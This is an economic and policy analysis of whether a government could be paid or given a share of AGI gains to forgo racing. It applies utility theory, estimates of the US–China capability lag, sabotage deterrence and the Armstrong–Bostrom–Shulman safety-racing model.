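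| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The 7.1% figure is small because utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, a person's utility in a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would add only a seventh of the possible total. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, which at Jones's discount rate halves the advantage of getting there at once, to about 7%. With γ of 1 or less there is no ceiling, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

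The last two columns matter for a buyer of restraint because the ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to longer lives. With γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, more than any increase in consumption could. If the planner also gives much more weight to future generations, a halved death rate makes a risk above 90% worth taking in the singularity case, even with γ = 3. A government that expects AGI to cure cancer may therefore want much more than the ceilings for wealth suggest, unless the buyer can also offer longer lives.

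Jones also finds that poorer people should accept larger gambles, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If the same holds for states, a poorer rival would require a larger payment relative to its income, though a given sum from a rich buyer would also be worth more to it.

### From persons to states

Bernoulli and Jones describe people, but a state has no desires of its own. Its government decides on behalf of millions, and its leaders have personal interests.

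The best evidence that governments think extra wealth loses value comes from their rules for judging public projects. The British Treasury's handbook, the Green Book, has long used a discount rate that assumes γ = 1 when comparing generations, and it suggests 1.3 for comparing richer and poorer households. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget recommended 1.4 for comparing income groups, in a revision of its Circular A-4 that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025. Most of these values are slightly above 1, the logarithmic case, so the payment a state would demand has a ceiling, but a high one. At 1.3, a state with a one-in-five chance of an unlimited prize would want 110% of its wealth to give up that chance, compared with 25% at γ = 2. These rules were made for roads, clinics and regulations, and no government has said that it values a lead in AI the same way.

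Some economic theory suggests that governments should care less about risk than their citizens do. Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government can almost ignore the riskiness of a public investment, because it divides the gains and losses among so many taxpayers that each one's share is tiny. This would push a state towards linear utility and a high price. But the argument applies to projects that are small compared with the economy, such as a dam. If AGI multiplies national wealth by 1,000 and everyone shares in it, each citizen's wealth also grows a thousandfold, so each share of the gain is still enormous.

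Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas raised a related doubt in a letter of 1732. He accepted the logarithmic rule for a man judging his own prospects, but thought the case was different for a third person who must value someone else's prospects fairly, as a judge would. A government is often in that position. If it applies one rule to everybody regardless of their wealth, it is again valuing prospects by their average payoff.

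Leaders also may not value extra wealth the way the public does. A president who expects to be remembered for winning the race, or to lose office for conceding it, may care little whether national income rises by 50% or 100%.

### Whether security levels off

Extra security, like extra wealth, may be worth less to a state that already has plenty. A state that can already destroy any attacker gains little from a second means of doing so. Britain and France stopped at several hundred nuclear warheads during the Cold War, while the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands. The superpowers later dismantled most of theirs. China also kept a small arsenal for decades, which suggests its leaders thought a few hundred warheads were enough. But China had about 600 by 2025 and was still adding more, so the number that seems enough can rise when a rival's defences improve or a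 government's ambitions grow.

If AGI provides security through deterrence, a state needs only enough to deter attack, and a buyer who can guarantee that much has little else to pay for. Aschenbrenner claims that AGI is different, because a small lead would cancel the other side's deterrent.

In that case security would jump at a threshold. Bernoulli saw that his rule fails here, and gave the example of a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The prisoner values that gain more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli considered such cases "exceedingly rare exceptions", but they may be common among states. Suppose a state has wealth of 1, needs 10 to be safe, and cares only about being safe. Any chance of reaching 10 by racing is better than staying at 1, so it will refuse every payment below 9. This is true whether its chance is 1% or 50%, and whether the prize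 is 10 or 10 billion. A finite payment can therefore buy restraint, but only if money can buy the security the state needs.

When money cannot, a ceiling on utility makes the buyer's task harder, because the payment loses value too. Take the state with γ = 2 and a one-in-five chance of an unlimited prize, and assume that a race it does not win ends in a tie that leaves it with 1. If it stops, there is some chance that its rival wins, takes back the payment and leaves it with half of its original wealth. The payment it wants rises steeply with that chance:

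| Chance that the rival takes back the payment | Payment wanted, as a multiple of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.5 |
| 35% | 5.5 |
| 40% or more | no finite payment is enough |

Even infinite wealth in the good case has a utility of only 1, which cannot make up for a 40% chance of losing half of everything. A government with logarithmic utility never stops valuing more money, so if the prize is finite it has a finite price even when the chance of losing the payment is well above 40%. If the prize is unlimited, it has no finite price even when the payment is safe. Diminishing value therefore lowers the price of giving up a gain but can make the price of accepting a danger infinite. (If γ is 1 or more, utility also has no floor, so a small chance of total ruin can dominate the whole calculation.)

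Security might instead depend on rank. If two governments care only about which of them is ahead, and agree about the odds, no payment between them can make both better off, because anything that improves the seller's position worsens the buyer's. A third party could pay them both, but equal payments would be worthless to them because their ranks wouldn't change. Evenly matched rivals might accept mutual restraint without payment, since neither expects to gain from racing. Restraint would fail if one of them were confident of winning, because that state would want a better rank than the other could accept. Governments that also value prosperity or fear a war could still both gain from a deal.

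American chip policy offers evidence for more than one of these patterns. In September 2022, then national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies like advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government that means this values every increase in its lead. Trump's suggestion that China could buy chips once they are no longer the best fits the older policy better, since it treats a lead of a few years as enough. A buyer would have a far better chance of getting restraint from a government that thinks a fixed lead is enough, because the buyer could offer to preserve that lead.

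## The case that the prize is smaller and less likely than claimed

The payment a government would ask for giving up its chance at a lead in AI depends on how likely it is to get that lead and how much of the gain it could keep. The argument that the price is unaffordable rests on p × V, where p is the chance of winning and V is the value of the whole prize. The disagreements are easier to follow if V is split into G, the total gain that AGI brings to the world, and k, the fraction the winner keeps. A government that measures the prize in dollars should then value racing at p × k × G.

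Suppose AGI would add $1,000 trillion to world output. A planner who expects a one-in-five chance of winning the race, and thinks the winner would keep half of the gain, values racing at $100 trillion. A planner who expects a one-in-fifty chance, and thinks the winner would keep a twentieth, values it at $1 trillion. Both expect AGI to add the same amount to world output, but the second could be bought out for a hundredth of the first's price.

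### When low odds matter

Doubts about p and k do not lower the price if the government maximizes expected dollars and the expected value of G is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game, because a billionth of an infinite value is still infinite.

If the government's utility has a ceiling, the payment it would require depends heavily on its chance of winning, p, because with γ = 2 the certainty equivalent of racing can't exceed 1/(1 − p) times its present wealth. The fraction of the gains it would keep matters much less. The table shows the smallest payment, as a multiple of present wealth, that a state would accept if winning and keeping everything would multiply its wealth by 1,000 and not winning would leave its wealth unchanged.

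| | Linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance, winner keeps everything | 200 | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| 2% chance, winner keeps everything | 20 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 20% chance, winner keeps a tenth of the gain | 20 | 1.52 | 0.247 |

For the linear government, cutting the odds to a tenth lowers the price as much as cutting the winner's fraction to a tenth. With γ = 2, cutting the odds to a tenth removes more than nine-tenths of the price, but cutting the fraction to a tenth barely changes it, because a hundredfold gain already brings the state close to its maximum utility. The fraction would have to be tiny to lower the price much. If the winner kept a thousandth of the gain, enough to double its wealth, the price would fall to 0.11.

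So governments that value each extra dollar less as they get richer should respond to evidence about who is likely to win, while governments that value every dollar equally should respond to evidence about how much winners keep.

### How far behind the follower is

The lag between American and Chinese models is the best-measured part of the odds of winning the prize. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, and most other estimates are similar. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI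 Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14.

Chinese companies are also ahead in open models, which anyone can download and run, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The gap between the best private models and the best downloadable ones is therefore probably about the same as the gap between the United States and China.

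A simple model can convert the follower's lag into a probability that it reaches AGI first. Suppose both countries will reach AGI, and the difference between their arrival dates follows a bell curve centred on today's lag. The follower's chance of arriving first then depends on how wide the curve is. The two standard deviations below are invented.

| Lag | Follower's chance if the standard deviation is 6 months | 12 months |
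|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 34% | 42% |
| 7 months | 12% | 28% |
| 9 months | 7% | 23% |
| 13 months | 2% | 14% |

With γ = 2, a follower with a 28% chance would ask for at most 39% of its wealth, and one with a 12% chance would ask for at most 14%. The disagreement between two months and nine months therefore matters a lot to a buyer. Nobody has measured well how predictable AI progress is, and that uncertainty also matters a lot to a buyer.

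China's lag would be longer if its companies could not learn from American ones. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese companies make up half of that lead by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The ChinaTalk article puts the share they make up somewhat higher, because a follower can also buy older training data cheaply, hear about new techniques or steal them.

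American companies are trying to stop this. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. A model that writes code still has to show its code and the actions it takes, and these are useful for training even when its reasoning is hidden.

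This dependence changes what each country's restraint is worth. If American laboratories held new models back for six months longer, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. In the small gamble at the beginning, a state that stops alone falls from 100 units to 50. A leader whose rival depends on copying it would fall less, and would ask for a smaller payment to slow down. ChinaTalk applies this only to slower development and delayed releases. If the leader stopped altogether, its rival would eventually have nothing left to copy, and would pass the leader at whatever speed it could manage alone.

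A state that stops also keeps some of its chance of winning, because it can start again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states' incentives in a treaty to depend sensitively on the capability gap, and examines how fast an outsider could close it. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If restarting is that quick, a state that agrees to a limit mainly gives up the progress it would have made in the meantime, and should charge for that progress rather than for its entire chance of winning.

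### Whether arriving first is winning

Being first is worth a great deal only if it settles the contest. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls the idea of a single finish line and victor misleading, because the United States and China are following different paths to leadership.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbered levels of AI capability to suggest that a decisive strategic advantage may require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Racers seem to assume that at some level, being one level ahead is enough. If each level took two months, a seven-month lead would amount to only three or four levels.

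They think large gaps will be hard to open, partly because pushing the frontier forward may be harder than catching up with it. Theft is another reason, since a thief with enough skill to run and improve a stolen model could wipe out most of a lead at once. AI companies are generally believed to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states, and a few months' work would not get them to level four.

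They then revise their payoff table. Racing alone now earns 3 instead of 4, the same as mutual restraint, and racing against a racer earns 1 instead of 2 because of the risk of catastrophe. A state whose rival holds back no longer gains anything by racing, so even a tiny payment would make restraint the better choice. If the rival raced, a payment slightly above 1 would be enough. But the result depends on lowering the payoff from racing alone by exactly one. If racing alone earned 3.5, racing would still beat restraint whatever the rival did. The revised table reflects their judgement that the advantage is doubtful, but it adds no evidence for that judgement.

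An obvious objection is that AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that progress at that speed makes people more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no state has the advantage. That risk lowers the odds of winning, but it is not reassuring.

Military claims are harder to settle. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. He concludes that even a state with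 an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

The attacker would have to destroy virtually every enemy warhead, since a strike that destroyed 99% of China's would leave about six. A superintelligence might be able to do this, and Fearon's argument is about AGI, but a planner would have to be nearly certain of success before using the advantage. Without that certainty, the planner has gained much less than Aschenbrenner describes.

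Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that racers tend to merge: that an AI capable of giving a superpower decisive advantage could exist, and that the United States could build it soon enough, under present conditions, to justify the investment. He doubts the second, and points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Iraq is a doubtful example, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein. Also, none of these wars threatened the survival of the United States, and it might try harder against a rival that did.

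His more useful point is that the leading state might gain an advantage that falls short of dominance. It might be able to win a war, but with heavy losses, or get better terms in negotiations without being able to dictate them. Governments have bargained over advantages like these for centuries, since they are finite and other states can offer something comparable in exchange.

### Lowering a rival's odds

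Rivals can also deliberately reduce a state's chance of winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. The methods would include secretly corrupting a model's training, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. The writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

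The threat helps a buyer of restraint by lowering the price the seller will accept. If a state has a 20% chance of winning and its rivals would stop it nine times in ten, its real chance is 2%. In the table above, that lowers the price with γ = 2 from a quarter of the state's wealth to a fiftieth. The threat also helps a state that fears stopping alone. No finite payment was enough when the rival had a 40% chance of winning and taking the payment back. If the state kept the means to sabotage its rival and could halve that chance, a payment equal to its wealth would be enough. Even with the threat, no finite payment would be enough for a government with linear utility and an infinite prize.

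Stability requires deliberate measures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists clear rules for escalation, AI infrastructure that rivals can observe, and data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend AI deterrence against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are sympathetic but raise several problems. Better algorithms and chips don't depend on a few giant data centres, so sabotage would slow a rival without stopping it for good. States' cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage, even in wartime. If projects become hard to infiltrate, only missiles are left, and a government might fire them at a data centre that it wrongly believes is training a dangerous model. The threat also deters only governments that believe in it. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, adds that many attacks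 could stay covert, and a victim that doesn't know who attacked it has nobody to threaten in return.

Buyers also face a timing problem if sabotage only causes a delay. The seller's price would stay low only until the delay ended, so a buyer would have to sign an agreement before then. Even then, the seller would ask for more than its present odds justify, because it would know that those odds will recover.

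Trade pressure is a less violent means to the same end. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that the rational American response was to collaborate. By October 2026 they had added, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

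Pressure of this kind raises the cost of refusing a deal. A state with γ = 2 and a 5% chance of an unlimited prize would normally ask for about 5.3% of its wealth to stop. If refusing also costs it 3% of its wealth in lost trade, it will settle for about 2.1%. If refusing costs 5%, it should stop without any payment. If the restricted goods are advanced chips, restricting them also lowers the state's chance of winning the prize. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* quotes IFP's estimate that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese analysts admit in private that their AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, although officials insist in public that China does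 not want them.

But China can retaliate. It restricted rare earths during the 2025 trade war, and Trump lowered tariffs and sought a truce. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, said that Washington has to "tread carefully" for this reason, and that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components. If each side can cost the other 3% of its wealth, the threat may not be credible.

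The threat also has to depend on what China does. According to Hindustan Times, American politicians are considering tighter chip controls for domestic reasons, whatever China does about AI. A government that expects to lose the chips anyway has nothing to gain by agreeing. And pressure can make a rival try harder even as it lowers the rival's odds of success. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

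### What inventors have kept

William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate of the share of an innovation's value that innovators keep. His *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) covers US businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. When an innovation lowers a firm's production costs and the firm keeps part of the saving, its prices fall by less than its costs and its profits rise above the normal return on capital. Nordhaus estimated the size of this effect from national productivity and profit figures. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society. They started with about 7% and lost roughly a fifth of what remained to competition each year, which leaves less than 1% after ten years.

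The figure is an average over half a century of ordinary innovation, and some inventors did far better. It also describes firms, whereas a state counts its consumers' gains as well as its companies' profits, so its fraction would be much larger.

Suppose AGI adds 100 units of value to the world, the winning country's companies keep 2.2, and the rest goes to users everywhere in proportion to national output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it gets 2.2 + 24.5 = 26.7 units if an American company wins. If a Chinese company wins and sells to everyone, the United States still gets 24.5, so it gives up only 2.2 units by holding back alone. It gives up far more if both countries hold back, because then nobody gets the 100 units. On security grounds the order is reversed, since stopping alone is dangerous and stopping together sacrifices little. A buyer of restraint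 therefore needs to know whether the state wants AGI for economic gain or for security.

The calculation assumes that the winner would sell to its rivals, which is becoming less certain. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes an American system in which officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release to the public. He writes that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

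*Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), by the economist David Teece, explains that inventors often fail to profit because, when others can copy an invention, the profit goes to whoever owns the assets needed to sell it, such as factories, service networks or an established brand. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner to the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost its market lead, and within eight it had left the business, beaten by companies with better marketing and support. For AI the corresponding assets are chips, electricity, data centres and customers, and no single country has all of them. GZERO Media puts the United States ahead in capital and computing power, and China ahead in power generation and in putting AI to use in government and industry.

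In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a related idea to whole countries. He argues that power shifted to the countries that most widely adopted general-purpose technologies, which spread through and change most of the economy, and that leading in a new industry mattered less. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across its factories, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers, and became the leading economy. In the late twentieth century Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook it.

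If Ding is right, a government could accept a limit on frontier AI and still gain most of what it wants by spreading the AI it already has. China's "AI Plus" plan fits this view. Such a government should ask for little in return for accepting the limit, provided that it does not restrict ordinary uses.

So far, AI has resembled an easily copied product. Asia Society reports that the most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and companies with long contracts probably switch less readily. Prices have also fallen. According to Stanford University's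 AI Index (2025), the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 dropped from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

Revenue at the leading American laboratories has nevertheless grown quickly. Some of this may come from an advantage that imitators cannot copy, and ChinaTalk argues that if American companies delayed their releases, Chinese companies would not necessarily gain the lost revenue. But Nordhaus measured profits, not revenue. The laboratories spend heavily on computing power, much of it to replace models that competitors will soon match. Until one of them can stop spending and keep its customers, growing sales are weak evidence of what fraction of the gains a winner would keep.

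### What would break the pattern

Nordhaus and Ding describe technologies that did not improve themselves. If AI began to do most AI research and progress became ten times faster, a seven-month lag would equal nearly six years of progress at the old speed. Copying would still help the follower, but only if the leader let outsiders use its best systems.

The gap could also widen through economic growth. If two similar economies both grow at a steady 30% a year and one is a year ahead, the leader is always 30% larger. If growth speeds up as the economies get bigger, the ratio itself grows. Suppose output first doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on. A leader that starts a year before its rival is about 14% larger when the rival starts. Seven years after its own start, the leader is twice as large as the rival. It is three times as large after seven and a half years, and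 eleven times as large shortly before the end of the eighth. Its output would then become infinite, so no real economy could follow this path to the end. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that a country could come to dominate the world economy this way, without attacking anyone.

Teece's argument would also weaken, because an AGI that can design factories, run a sales force and write the software customers need would supply some of the assets EMI lacked. Ding's account depends on the people who spread a new technology, and they might matter less if the technology could explain and install itself.

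None of this has happened on the scale that the argument requires. Growth that keeps accelerating needs mines, power plants and factories to double as fast as software, and the leader would have to reach that point before its rivals copied it, stole its models or attacked it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country could quickly turn AI into large numbers of weapons, because progress in robotics is slow. On present evidence, k is small for companies that sell AI, and a government that expects it to be near 1 is betting that the future will differ sharply from that evidence. This may be a reasonable bet for a planner who takes self-improving AI seriously, but it shouldn't be the starting assumption.

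Getting rich from AGI also conflicts with using it to dominate other countries. A company earns money from a model by letting people use it, including competitors who learn from its outputs. A government that wants a military advantage would do better to keep its strongest systems secret, but would then lose much of the revenue. If AGI is sold, competitors will erode the commercial gains. Secrecy may make the advantage last longer, but it gives rivals who can't see what the AGI does more reason to fear it and to attack the project.

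Even a secret lead may not bring dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. American bombs were few and hard to deliver, so Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that superintelligence would be different.

A government's price for restraint depends on what it believes about the AGI race, whether or not it is right. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who say a slower United States would let China win misread China's capabilities. His title refers to the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, which led the United States to build more of its own. Mueller similarly warns that, with AGI, a government could attack because it fears a rival is close to being capable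 of a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is a technical fantasy. Better information about where rivals stand could lower the price of restraint, but only if the government trusts the source.

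## The case for paying in shares of the AGI gains

A buyer and a seller of restraint can disagree about what AGI is worth and still agree on a share of it. Suppose the seller expects AGI to add $1,000 trillion to world output and gives itself a 20% chance of winning all of it, while the buyer expects AGI to add only $10 trillion. If the seller values every dollar equally, it will hold out for $200 trillion, twenty times the total gain the buyer expects. A 20% share would satisfy the seller just as well, and the buyer would expect it to cost $2 trillion. The buyer would pay little or nothing if AGI produced only small gains or none.

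### The smallest acceptable share

Racing alone for a gain of V, with a chance p of winning, is worth pV to a government with linear utility if losing costs it nothing. The alternative is a pool, a joint project that succeeds with chance q and gives the state a fraction s of the same gain, which is worth sqV. The state should join when sqV is at least pV. V appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

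s ≥ p/q

A state with a one-in-five chance of winning alone needs a fifth of a pool that is certain to succeed, or a quarter of a pool that has an 80% chance. The required share is the same whether the gain is a trillion dollars or a trillion trillion. If the pool is less likely to succeed than the state is on its own, even a 100% share is too little.

The smallest share a state would accept is much lower if its utility is curved. The earlier gamble, a 20% chance of going from a wealth of 1 to 1,000, was worth a sure 200.8 with linear utility, 3.98 with logarithmic utility and 1.25 with γ = 2. A share s of a pool that is certain to succeed would leave the state with 1 + 999s. To match those sums, s must be at least 20%, 0.30% and 0.025% respectively.

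Larger prizes lower the share further, unless utility is linear:

| Prize, as a multiple of present wealth | Smallest share, linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 20% | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.30% | 0.025% |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.0015% | 0.000025% |

With γ = 2, the state never wants a payment above 0.25 units, and with logarithmic utility the payment it wants grows far more slowly than the prize. In both cases, the payment is a shrinking share of the prize as the prize grows.

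When everyone knows how large the prize will be and the pool is certain to succeed, a share is worth the same as a fixed transfer, since 0.30% of 999 units is the same 2.98 units as before. A share works better when the size of the prize is unknown. In Menger's game, the prizes are 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ and so on, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and no fixed payment is enough for a government with logarithmic utility. If that government is instead offered a tenth of whatever the pool yields, it would receive 10, 10³, 10⁷ and so on, which it values at 1, 3, 7 and so on. Multiplied by their chances, these add 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on to its expected utility, while racing with a 20% chance of winning adds only 0.2 for each prize. Both totals are infinite, so expected utility alone can't rank them, but the share adds more than racing does at every prize.

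States that hold back will probably wait longer for their gains, so they would need larger shares. If the pool succeeds ten years later than a race would, and governments discount the future at 3% a year, the smallest shares in the example rise from 20% to 27%, from 0.30% to 0.54% and from 0.025% to 0.037%.

The fear of losing works the other way. It raised the price of stopping alone, but a state that joins a pool with its rivals no longer has a winner to fear. If losing the race would halve the state's wealth, the logarithmic government will join for 0.13%, and the government with γ = 2 will join for nothing, provided its rivals join too. (All these figures assume that the pool pays what it owes, a difficulty that proposals such as the Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits, try to solve.)

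### Rivals who both expect to win

The shares in a pool can't add up to more than 100%. If every government has linear utility, each wants a share of p/q, where p is its estimate of its own chances, so the shares fit only if these estimates add up to no more than q.

Suppose two states each start with 1 unit of wealth and think they have a 60% chance of winning a prize that would raise it to 1,000. Both think a joint project would have a 90% chance. With linear utility, each wants two-thirds of the gain, so no split can satisfy both. With logarithmic utility, each wants enough to end with 1,000^(0.6/0.9) = 100 units, or 9.9% of the gain, so about four-fifths is left over. With a relative risk aversion of γ = 2, each wants about 0.2%.

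When the prize is this large, governments with diminishing returns to wealth can agree to share it even if both are very overconfident about winning. Two governments with logarithmic utility would both accept an even split until each put its own chance of winning above 81%, when their estimates would add up to 162%. Much less overconfidence would prevent a deal over a small prize. If AGI would only double a state's wealth, the same two governments, each with its 60% estimate, would want 59% apiece and the deal would fail. The belief that the prize is enormous, which makes a fixed payment look hopeless, therefore also makes these governments easier to satisfy with a share.

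Two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning can reasonably add up to more than 100%. In the earlier bell-curve example with the follower seven months behind, a leader that believes the standard deviation is six months gives itself an 88% chance, and a follower that believes it is twelve months gives itself 28%. They agree about the lag and disagree only about how predictable AI progress is, but their estimates add up to 116%. With linear utility, they can't divide even a pool that is certain to succeed. With logarithmic utility and a prize of 1,000, the leader would accept 44% and the follower 0.6%.

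Governments also gain by exaggerating their chances of winning. With logarithmic utility, a state that persuades the others that its chance is 60% rather than 20% can ask for 6.2% of a guaranteed pool instead of 0.30%. Even a large surplus may not produce agreement, because the parties still have to divide the four-fifths of the pool left after each gets the minimum it would accept.

### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

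Eric Drexler thinks that quarrels over how to divide a prize become less important as the prize grows. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) asked what happens to rivalry when two parties can expect a thousand times their present resources. The title refers to what economists call Pareto-preferred outcomes, in which at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off.

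He begins with two parties dividing one unit of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the total grows by 50%, both can gain, but a greedy party can still do great harm. If each starts with half a unit and one takes 90% of the enlarged total, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. After a thousandfold expansion, the party left with 10% has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

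Drexler argues that grabbing more than a reasonable share therefore brings little benefit and a real risk, because others will resist. His talk gives no figures for the risk, but the example supplies some. Suppose a state can accept half of the enlarged total or fight for 90%, and that a failed fight leaves it with only what it has now. The table shows how likely the fight must be to succeed before it is worth trying:

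| | Linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows by 50% | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| Total grows 1,000-fold | 56% | 92% | 99.96% |

Under linear utility a confident state will still fight for a thousandfold prize. With γ = 2 it needs near-certainty.

Drexler used logarithmic utility in his talk only for illustration, and his argument that a 50% share and a 90% share feel alike does not strictly depend on it, as he says himself. A 90% share is 1.8 times a 50% share, so a government with logarithmic utility would value the difference at 0.85 of a doubling, however large the total is. A footnote in a written version, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, points out that logarithmic utility treats a rise in yearly income from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the first.

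He concludes that people judge outcomes from where they stand now, so their utility is in effect more curved than the logarithm. With γ = 2, the advantage of a 90% share over a 50% share falls from 0.30 after a 50% expansion to 0.0004 after a thousandfold one, on a scale where the highest possible utility is 1. A government with logarithmic utility should still usually accept half (the 92% in the table), but only because refusing would risk about ten doublings to gain less than one more.

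In the same footnote, Drexler says it is important that states face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion, a condition that is harder for them to meet. A thousandfold expansion equals about 17 successive expansions of 50%. If governments reopen the division after each one, they face the top row of the table every time, and a state with logarithmic utility that thinks it has an even chance of grabbing 90% should try. A deal on shares would have to come before the growth and hold until the growth was largely over.

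Status and power are further difficulties. Drexler thinks a vast increase in wealth can ease concern about rank to some degree, since the rich can stay ahead while everyone lives well. In the talk, the billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. He accepts that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He claims, much more boldly, that defences can be stable even when one side has far more resources, but says that working this out is beyond the scope of the article. Aschenbrenner's case for racing assumes the opposite. If he is right, a state with 10% of an economy a thousand times larger would be rich but defenceless, and the size of its share would do little to reassure it.

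Drexler also said in 2018 that serious policy discussion could not yet start from these assumptions. He proposed that informal groups prepare agreements acceptable to both the US military and the Chinese Communist Party, so that drafts would be ready when events gave governments a "hard shove".

### A stake in the rival's success

If some states keep racing, a share in the winner's gains may still make them race more carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with a number called enmity.

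In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

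When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all face the same tradeoff. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning safely is worth e more than letting a rival win safely. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en). If that is more than 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at e = 1, 33% at e = 0.75 and zero at e = 0.5.

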